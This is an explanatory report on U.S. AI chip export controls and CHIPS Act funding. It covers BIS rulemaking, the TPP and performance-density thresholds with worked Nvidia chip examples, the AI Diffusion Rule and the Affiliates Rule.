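# U.S. Chip Export Controls and the CHIPS Act: How Congress and Federal Agencies Shape Access to AI Computing

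## The chips, the agencies and the two laws

The United States government affects who can obtain computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. It restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and it subsidises domestic chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Commerce Department runs both programmes. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules, while an office created inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) administers the subsidies.

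The restrictions mainly target China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), from the research arm of Congress, describes their aims as preventing China from obtaining advanced chips or the ability to make them, while preserving the American lead in chips and AI.

### Why AI takes so many processors

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Nearly all the work is multiplying and adding grids of these numbers. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a processor that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than a general-purpose one that performs a few at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies such as Nvidia and AMD first built to draw images on screens, are also well suited to this work.

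By a common rule of thumb, training an AI model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. One processor sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would take about 2,850 years to do this, while 16,000 of them sharing the work perfectly would take about 65 days.

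Running a finished model takes much less arithmetic per word, but memory becomes a constraint. At two bytes each, those 400 billion parameters fill 800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least six chips, and a popular service runs many copies. The chips must also exchange results quickly, or they sit idle. This is why regulators have taken an interest in memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed.

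### One chip's journey

The H200, whose sale to China became a central dispute in 2026, passes through many companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chip but does not manufacture it. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023) calls such a company "fabless" and calls a company that makes chips from other firms' designs a "foundry". Designers depend on specialised software, so Washington can impose controls as early as the design stage. In May 2025, BIS reportedly sent letters to three major suppliers restricting sales of that software to China.

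Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then fabricates the chip in Taiwan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a fabrication plant, or fab, places transistors and other tiny components on a silicon wafer, and the manufacturer cuts the wafer into individual dies and tests them. BIS restricts the machines that a Chinese fab would need to make comparable chips. It also claims authority, under a foreign direct product rule, over chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Without that rule, a chip could go straight from Taiwan to Shanghai without coming under American law.

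High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), describing the memory as necessary for advanced AI models. The restriction also matters for China's own chips, since some experts consider HBM the main obstacle to producing Huawei's Ascend processors in quantity.

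Packaging joins the processor and memory into one working part. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips handled by foundries and packaging firms are controlled data-centre chips, and it limits how a company can overcome that presumption. Manufacturers such as Supermicro, Lenovo and Foxconn build the finished chips into servers. The export rules also cover the servers, since a buyer could otherwise import the same processors inside them.

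The chips end up in data centres, whose owners may rent them out over a network. Chinese companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips this way in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 BIS responded by requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that serve such customers on a large scale.

H200 chips sold to China are made in Taiwan, then shipped to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory before they go to China. A 25% import tariff applies when they enter the United States.

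### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its rules as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The term also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a deemed export. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as servers going from Malaysia to China. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, such as a Singapore firm selling its servers to another company in Singapore.

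None of these definitions mentions remote use of a chip. A company in Beijing that rents time on a server in Malaysia receives no shipment, and the server may never change hands. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a licence from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips knowing what the data centre will do. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to the remote use itself.

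An item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number. Number 3A090 covers high-performance chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter A marks hardware, as opposed to software or technology. Performance thresholds determine which chips fall under 3A090.

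BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a U.S. arms embargo. It includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chip rules usually list Macau separately. They often classify a buyer by its headquarters rather than its address, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing parent can count as a D:5 company.

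The Entity List names foreign companies and people that the government believes are acting, or may act, against U.S. security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to supply them with listed goods and sometimes with many other items. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this list. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. For example, Huawei, which has been on the list since 2019, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS never listed Honor. From 2022, BIS relied more on controls that restrict exports of a technology to a whole country.

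A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. It reviews others case by case, with no starting presumption.

### ECRA: the power to restrict

Congress passed ECRA in August 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. *Export Control Reform* (2019), the act's text in the United States Code, directs the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under U.S. jurisdiction. The commerce secretary acts on the president's behalf, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy. The commerce secretary must keep lists of controlled items and of threatening foreign persons and end uses, and may attach conditions to licences, suspend them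 or revoke them. The act also provides for notifying a company individually that it needs a licence, which BIS does in what exporters call "is informed" letters.

Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China can both cite ECRA's statement of policy. It calls for controls on items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, and for preserving American military superiority. It also permits controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", calls for protecting the competitiveness of American firms, and states that restrictions on goods widely available elsewhere are generally less effective when one country imposes them alone. BIS relied on the passages about military potential and human rights when it restricted HBM.

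ECRA sets no performance threshold for AI chips, so an administration can tighten or loosen the chip rules without a vote in Congress. The act also exempts the administration from much of the usual rulemaking procedure. One firm limit is that it forbids fees in connection with licence applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls it debatable whether the 25% tariff on China-bound H200s complies with that ban, and finds no court decision interpreting the ban.

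### The CHIPS Act: the money

The subsidies address a different concern, the decline of U.S. chip manufacturing. The U.S. share of world chip fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, as production grew in East Asia and many U.S. firms gave up manufacturing to concentrate on design. Shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic added to the concern. Congress authorised an incentive programme in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 but did not fund it until August 2022, through the CHIPS Act. Sargent and colleagues break down the funding as follows:

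| Purpose | Agency | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing incentives, including $2 billion for older types of chip | Commerce Department | $39 billion |
| Research and development | Commerce Department | $11 billion |
| Defence microelectronics research, prototyping and training | Defense Department | $2 billion |
| Supply-chain and technology security work with other governments | State Department | $500 million |
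| Workforce and education | National Science Foundation | $200 million |
| Open wireless network technology | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | $1.5 billion |

The first five lines add up to the $52.7 billion usually quoted for the act, which excludes the wireless fund. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary, that fund runs through NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. It pays for mobile network technology, not AI chips. Up to $6 billion of the manufacturing money could cover the government's cost for as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees.

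The act also created a tax credit for investment in factories that make chips or chip-making equipment. The credit was originally 25% and rose to 35% in 2025. It is separate from the appropriations in the table.

### Who does what

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| BIS | Writes the export rules, decides licence applications and investigates violations |
| CHIPS Program Office | Negotiates and manages factory awards; since March 2025 under the Commerce Department's U.S. Investment Accelerator |
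| State Department | Takes part in licence decisions, seeks matching controls from allies and runs the $500 million international fund |
| Defense Department | Takes part in licence decisions and funds chip work for military needs |
| Energy Department | Takes part in licence decisions and separately controls some nuclear technology |
| NTIA | Runs the wireless fund |
| House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees | Handle export-control legislation and oversee BIS |
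| Senate Commerce Committee and House Science Committee | Oversee NIST and its chip programmes |
| House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees | Handle the tax credit and tariffs |
| Appropriations Committees | Set agency budgets and follow the CHIPS money |
| House Select Committee on China | Investigates and presses for action, but cannot send bills to the floor |

The formal division of authority among agencies does not always show who writes the rules. When agencies disagree over a licence, the dispute goes to an Operating Committee chaired by BIS, which gives BIS considerable influence over the outcome. Yet when BIS announced the November 2026 data-centre rule, it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

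### Four kinds of decision

News reports often confuse four legal acts. Congress passes statutes, such as ECRA, and changing one generally takes another statute. Agencies issue regulations under powers that statutes grant. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sales still required a licence decision, and by May 2026 BIS had reportedly cleared H200 sales to ten Chinese firms. China has its own approval process for imports, so a US licence does not guarantee delivery. As of November 2026, an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission.

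A CHIPS Act award is a subsidy agreement between the Commerce Department and one company. The government normally pays as the company completes agreed stages of its project.

A rule can remain in place long after an agency announces that it will rescind it. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued that January. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, companies lacked clarity during those eighteen months about which parts of it still applied.

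### Main steps, 2018 to 2026

- August 2018: Congress enacts ECRA.
- 2019: BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List.
- May 2020: BIS extends its foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei.
- January 2021: The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 authorises chip factory subsidies.
- August 2022: President Biden signs the CHIPS Act.
- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
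- October 2023: BIS revises its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had modified for China.
- September 2024: The Commerce Department announces the first final CHIPS award for a commercial factory.
- December 2024: BIS restricts HBM and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind that rule.
- July 2025: Congress raises the factory tax credit to 35%.
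- August 2025: The Trump administration allows sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the proceeds, and agrees to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel.
- September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.
- November 2025: BIS suspends that ownership rule for a year, a pause it later prolongs to January 10, 2027.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200, and President Trump imposes the 25% tariff.
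- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

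## How the rules decide which chips are controlled

Control number 3A090, the entry for high-performance chips, identifies them by performance rather than by product name. An exporter calculates a chip's total processing performance and performance density and compares them with limits that BIS set in October 2023. Chip designers can do the same calculation in advance and aim just under the limits, as Nvidia has done repeatedly.

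### The two measures

Total processing performance (TPP) rates a chip's arithmetic speed. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

In a multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for these steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

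Data sheets already include the doubling, so TPP is the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. When different bit lengths give different results, the highest counts.

The TPP calculation must use the published speed for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip processes every number. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, usually twice as high, for models arranged so that the chip can skip many zeros. Using that figure would double the TPP.

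Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die in the package that uses non-planar transistors, the raised kind found in advanced chips. It excludes memory dies and logic dies with older, flat transistors, so a company cannot lower a chip's density by adding them to the package.

### The 2022 test and the chips built to pass it

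The first version of the test, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for China only if a chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by its bit length, had to reach 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connections to ordinary working memory did not count towards the second figure. Thea Kendler, then the bureau's official in charge of export administration, gave the equivalent in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (2022) as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, plus the 600-gigabyte link.

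The link-speed condition was aimed at large training jobs, but it also gave Nvidia an easy way to avoid the controls. A chip with slower links fell outside the rule, no matter how fast its arithmetic was.

The A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which ran at 400, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Reprogramming mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed.

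The H800 followed in 2023. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800* reported that Nvidia had cut the H100's link speed by about half, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the new chip. The H800 kept the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so it scored about 15,800 on the first condition, more than three times the limit, but still needed no licence. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia made these versions in response to controls that threatened hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

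BIS concluded that chips the 2022 rules left unrestricted could train AI models nearly as well as restricted chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek later confirmed this. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, notes that DeepSeek trained leading models on American chips that it could buy legally because the restrictions came late.

### The 2023 test

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test with two paragraphs, 3A090.a for the most powerful chips and 3A090.b for the next tier. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either of that paragraph's two conditions. The Bureau kept the same numbers when it reprinted the entry in February 2025.

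| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first condition | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second condition | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first condition | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second condition | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Neither paragraph covers a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and was not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS added this exemption so that the fixed thresholds would not cover more and more consumer chips as those chips improved.

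A data-centre chip in paragraph a needs a licence for China. The 2023 rule created an exception for chips in paragraph b that let an exporter ship to China after notifying BIS if the government raised no objection within 25 days. The exception also covered consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

The new entry does not contain the link-speed condition, although BIS told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping it. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised clients that BIS had removed the condition. The A800 and H800 therefore came under control because of their arithmetic speed alone.

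BIS reasoned that with only a TPP limit, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips, so the rules also set a density threshold. If a company divided the A100's 826-square-millimetre die into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each chip's density would still be 6.04, the same as the A100's, so it would be controlled under the second condition of paragraph a.

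Splitting the chip into four would avoid the control, since each smaller chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and the entry covers no chip below 1,600. Splitting is less attractive with newer designs. At the H100's density, a chip with a TPP under 1,600 would measure less than about 82 square millimetres, and a buyer would need ten of them, with extra packaging and wiring, to match one H100.

### Four chips worked through

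The table applies the 2023 test to four Nvidia chips, using the versions sold for multi-chip servers. The B200's speed figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, and its die area is an estimate for two large dies joined together.

| Chip | Dense speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP (speed × 16) | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
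| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Outside both paragraphs |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22.5 | 3A090.a |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and it falls just short of two limits. The first condition of paragraph b starts at a TPP of 2,400, which the H20 misses by 32, or 1.3%. Two trillion more operations per second at 16 bits would have made it a controlled chip. The second condition starts at a TPP of 1,600, which the H20 easily exceeds, but it also requires a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is about 9% lower.

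The H20 has a low density because its die is large. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia made the H20 by cutting down the silicon used in the H100, and made two smaller chips for China, the L20 and L2, in a similar way from other designs. The density calculation uses the full area of the die, even if much of its circuitry is switched off. With the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the H20 would have had a density of at least 3.2 and fallen under paragraph b. The density limit led Nvidia to use more advanced silicon than the H20's speed required.

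### What the measures miss

Neither figure includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, although this often determines how fast the chip can run a trained model. To produce each token for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, must read all 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations. An H100 does the arithmetic in about 0.07 milliseconds, but it reads the model at 3.4 terabytes per second, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The H20 needs about 0.5 milliseconds for the arithmetic, but it reads the model at 4 terabytes per second, which takes only 17.5 milliseconds.

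The H20 therefore produces each token sooner, even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. This fits the Institute for Progress's finding that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at running models, but Tom's Hardware puts the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower in AI work. Both can be right because the result depends on the job. When an operator serves many users with each reading of the memory, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and in this simplified example the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 44 simultaneous requests. Long conversations raise that number because the chip must also read stored data for each one. Training usually involves far more arithmetic for each byte read, which favours the H100.

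The measure also misses the difference between the H100 and H200. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* explains that the two chips have the same processing performance and logic die, but the H200 has more and better memory. Their TPP and density are identical. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats both processing performance and memory bandwidth as relevant to what Nvidia's chips can do.

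BIS has regulated memory bandwidth separately from the two formulas. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required licences for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. BIS's January 2026 policy on licences for China sets limits on both memory bandwidth and TPP (Federal Register, 2026).

TPP is also based on a chip's theoretical maximum speed, taken from the highest claim in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, which chips do not reach in practice. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, it reported reaching 38% to 43% of peak. The share depends on software, memory and links, so two chips with equal TPP can do different amounts of useful work. The peak itself can also vary for a single design. SemiAnalysis lists a liquid-cooled version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip at 2,500 trillion operations per second,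 which gives it a TPP of 40,000 rather than 36,000.

3A090 applies to each chip separately and doesn't limit how many a customer may connect. About 6,700 H20s have the same combined peak speed as 1,000 H100s. The 2022 test discouraged large clusters by restricting link speed. After that restriction was removed, Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's.

Other rules do depend on scale. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for chips that they know will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also depends on scale. Neither rule changes how an individual chip is classified.

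### A fixed line or a moving one

A fixed threshold gives companies certainty. Chips take years to design, and a designer who knows the limit can plan around it. An exporter or customs officer can check a chip with a data sheet and a calculator. BIS revised the formula with this in mind in 2023, after companies complained that the 2022 text did not define an "operation" and that they could not tell how to count them. The 2022 text had also based bit length on a calculation's inputs or its output, whichever was longer. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the sum at 32 bits, so the wording could be read two ways. The new formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

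Checking a chip's performance is harder for a factory that makes chips to another company's design. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced extra checks for manufacturers in January 2025, it warned that a customer could understate a chip's performance and that a foundry might be unable to tell, even from the design file. BIS therefore based the checks on what a manufacturer can verify, which is the production process and the approximate number of transistors. A manufacturer can generally clear a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is scheduled to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

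The choice also depends on what the controls are for. Kendler said in 2022 that the United States would stop trying to maintain a "relative" advantage in advanced chips and seek as large a lead as possible. A fixed threshold serves that aim because the gap between it and the best American chip grows without any new rule. The A100 was 4% above the 4,800 TPP threshold, the H100 is 3.3 times the threshold and the B200 is 7.5 times. Some published multiples are higher because they use the lowest TPP figure in the entry, 1,600. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* puts the B30A, a Blackwell chip proposed for China, at more than 18 times that figure.

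The widening gap is also the main argument against a fixed threshold. If Chinese companies can make large numbers of chips well above the threshold, American firms lose sales under the rule without it denying China much. BIS said in 2023 that the thresholds might need re-evaluation over time.

Two proposals in Congress differ on whether the limit on chip exports should change over time. The SAFE CHIPS Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would keep the limit fixed for 30 months by requiring the Commerce Department to refuse licences for more advanced chips. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House Select Committee on China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in 2025. American companies could sell China chips that are at most slightly better than those it can mass-produce itself, and the government would aim to hold China's total AI computing power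 to 10% of the American level. The 10% goal would address the number of chips as well as their quality. But officials would need reliable, regularly updated estimates of Chinese production, and exporters could no longer tell from a data sheet whether next year's chip would be legal to sell.

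## How the Commerce Department issues, suspends and withdraws export rules

BIS can change a chip threshold without warning, and the new limit can bind exporters the same day they first see it. BIS can also restrict a single company by private letter, or tell its staff not to enforce a rule it hasn't formally withdrawn. It has done all of these things since 2025, and companies have sometimes struggled to tell which rules applied to them.

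### From draft to published rule

Rules normally start inside BIS, where a Regulatory Policy Division works on the text with staff who know the technology. BIS then consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments, as ECRA directs. This can take a long time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, describes about a year of study with those departments and the intelligence agencies.

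If a rule counts as "significant" under a 1993 executive order, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it next and circulates the draft to other agencies for comment. The order allows 90 days for this review, but an urgent rule can clear in much less. Other rules skip this step.

The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the government's daily journal of rules and notices, usually posts an advance copy of a rule for "public inspection" a day or more before publication. BIS sometimes releases the text earlier. It announced the November 2026 data-centre rule on Sunday, November 15. The advance copy was posted on Monday, and the rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on Thursday.

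Most of the chip controls are interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then revises the rule if it sees a need, with no fixed deadline. It answered comments on its October 2022 chip rule a year later, in another interim final rule, and revised and clarified the 2023 text in a further one in 2024. BIS says requests from the public also led to the January 2025 checks for chip factories.

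| | AI Diffusion Rule | Affiliates Rule | Data-centre rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 15, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | November 19, 2026 |
| Took effect | January 13, 2025, with compliance due from May 15 | September 29, 2025 | November 19, 2026 |
| Comments due | May 15, 2025 | October 29, 2025 | January 19, 2027 |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | Mostly removed | Suspended through January 10, 2027 | In force |

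### What ECRA lets BIS skip

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual procedure for federal rules. An agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to the important ones and publishes the final rule, generally at least 30 days before it takes effect. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious", which often means the agency ignored evidence or failed to explain its choice.

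ECRA exempts export controls from nearly all of the usual rulemaking requirements. BIS used this exemption to issue *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a notice about the Affiliates Rule, without a proposal, a comment period or a delay before it took effect. The same section of ECRA also exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, so a chipmaker cannot use that act to argue that BIS chose the 4,800 TPP threshold without good evidence.

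Companies can still go to court on narrower grounds, by arguing that a control violates the Constitution or that BIS exceeded its powers under ECRA, but these cases are hard to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company argued that ECRA did not allow a listing on human rights grounds, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington found that this argument was unlikely to succeed.

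BIS must still offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil fine. The administration must also notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees in advance of proposed changes to the EAR, so some members of Congress can learn of a rule before the industry does.

### Letters and guidance

An "is informed" letter can take effect as soon as the company receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments. The letter binds only the recipient, so BIS must write separately to each competitor it wants to cover.

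The AI chip controls began with letters to companies. In August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and Nvidia disclosed this to investors five days later. The government published the rule in October.

BIS can also use a letter to apply an already announced rule early. The October 2023 chip rule gave companies 30 days to prepare. Six days after BIS released it, the government told Nvidia that the new licence requirements applied to its data-centre chips immediately.

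In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict AI models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on June 12. It required the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled access to both models.

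According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported methods for bypassing the models' safeguards. The government did not publish the order. Two weeks later, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department ended the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, so they lasted 18 days.

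An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned the letter's legal basis. The department had cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay noted a possible defence for Anthropic, which is that the EAR do not cover some software that is already widely available. The department withdrew the order before Anthropic had much time to test these arguments in court.

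BIS can also issue and revise guidance quickly. Guidance explains how BIS interprets its existing rules and officially creates no new duties, but companies take it seriously because BIS also investigates violations. In May 2025, BIS stated in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated U.S. export controls. It then replaced the release with a version that warned of the risks of using such chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the update to May 16, three days after the original.

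### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. Until then, the chip controls had applied mainly to China and other countries of concern. BIS argued that Chinese companies were getting around the controls by using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where no licence was necessary. The new rule therefore required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer.

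| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Germany, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No cap on chips for eligible companies |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland | Capped |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP) so that buyers could not import more computing power by choosing a different chip. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards this total. A separate exception let a single buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

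Companies that met security and reporting conditions could obtain more computing power. One kind of approval allowed a company to build up computing power equal to about 320,000 H100 chips in a single country by the end of 2027. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for a worldwide approval. Those that received it had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within that group of countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

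BIS set these limits because training the most advanced models requires very large clusters of chips, and it aimed to keep those clusters in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. A country in the middle group could still have built data centres for its hospitals, banks and universities, but it would have had trouble hosting a leading training cluster without an approved company.

The rule also controlled model weights, the parameters that training produces. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. BIS created a control number, 4E091, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times as many as the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier would need. The rule exempted models whose developers had published the weights.

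The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, and they had until January 2026 to meet a few of the conditions for approved data centres. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a risk research company.

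The announcement did not change the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement later. The worldwide licence requirement therefore stayed in the text of the EAR for another eighteen months. An exporter who shipped chips to India without a licence was breaking the written rule and relying on BIS's promise not to enforce it. The government generally has five years to bring a penalty case, so a later administration could in principle have penalised those shipments.

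The export rules were also unclear about rented computing, because the EAR's definition of an export does not mention remote use. The AI Diffusion Rule had partly closed this gap by presuming that some cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an unlawful export of model weights. After the May announcement, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that the gap appeared to have reopened. The guidance on AI training that BIS issued the same day did not replace the presumption.

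The lack of clarity that Morrison Foerster described also extended to parts of the rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

BIS settled most of these questions on November 19, 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which covers certain shipments that companies make while producing chips and servers. It also kept a change to the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which now applies to foreign-made chips whatever their destination. BIS stated in the notice that made these changes, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

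### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, a company on the Entity List could keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which put any business at least 50% owned by listed parties under the same restrictions as its owners. BIS added the stakes together, so the rule covered a business owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another.

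This moved much of the work from BIS to exporters. Checking a customer's name against a list takes seconds, but tracing its shareholders through several layers of holding companies can take weeks, and Chinese ownership records are often hard to obtain. An exporter unsure who owned a customer had to find out or apply for a licence.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025. Under the truce, the United States suspended the rule for a year, and China paused new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. BIS issued a formal notice of the suspension, which took effect on November 10.

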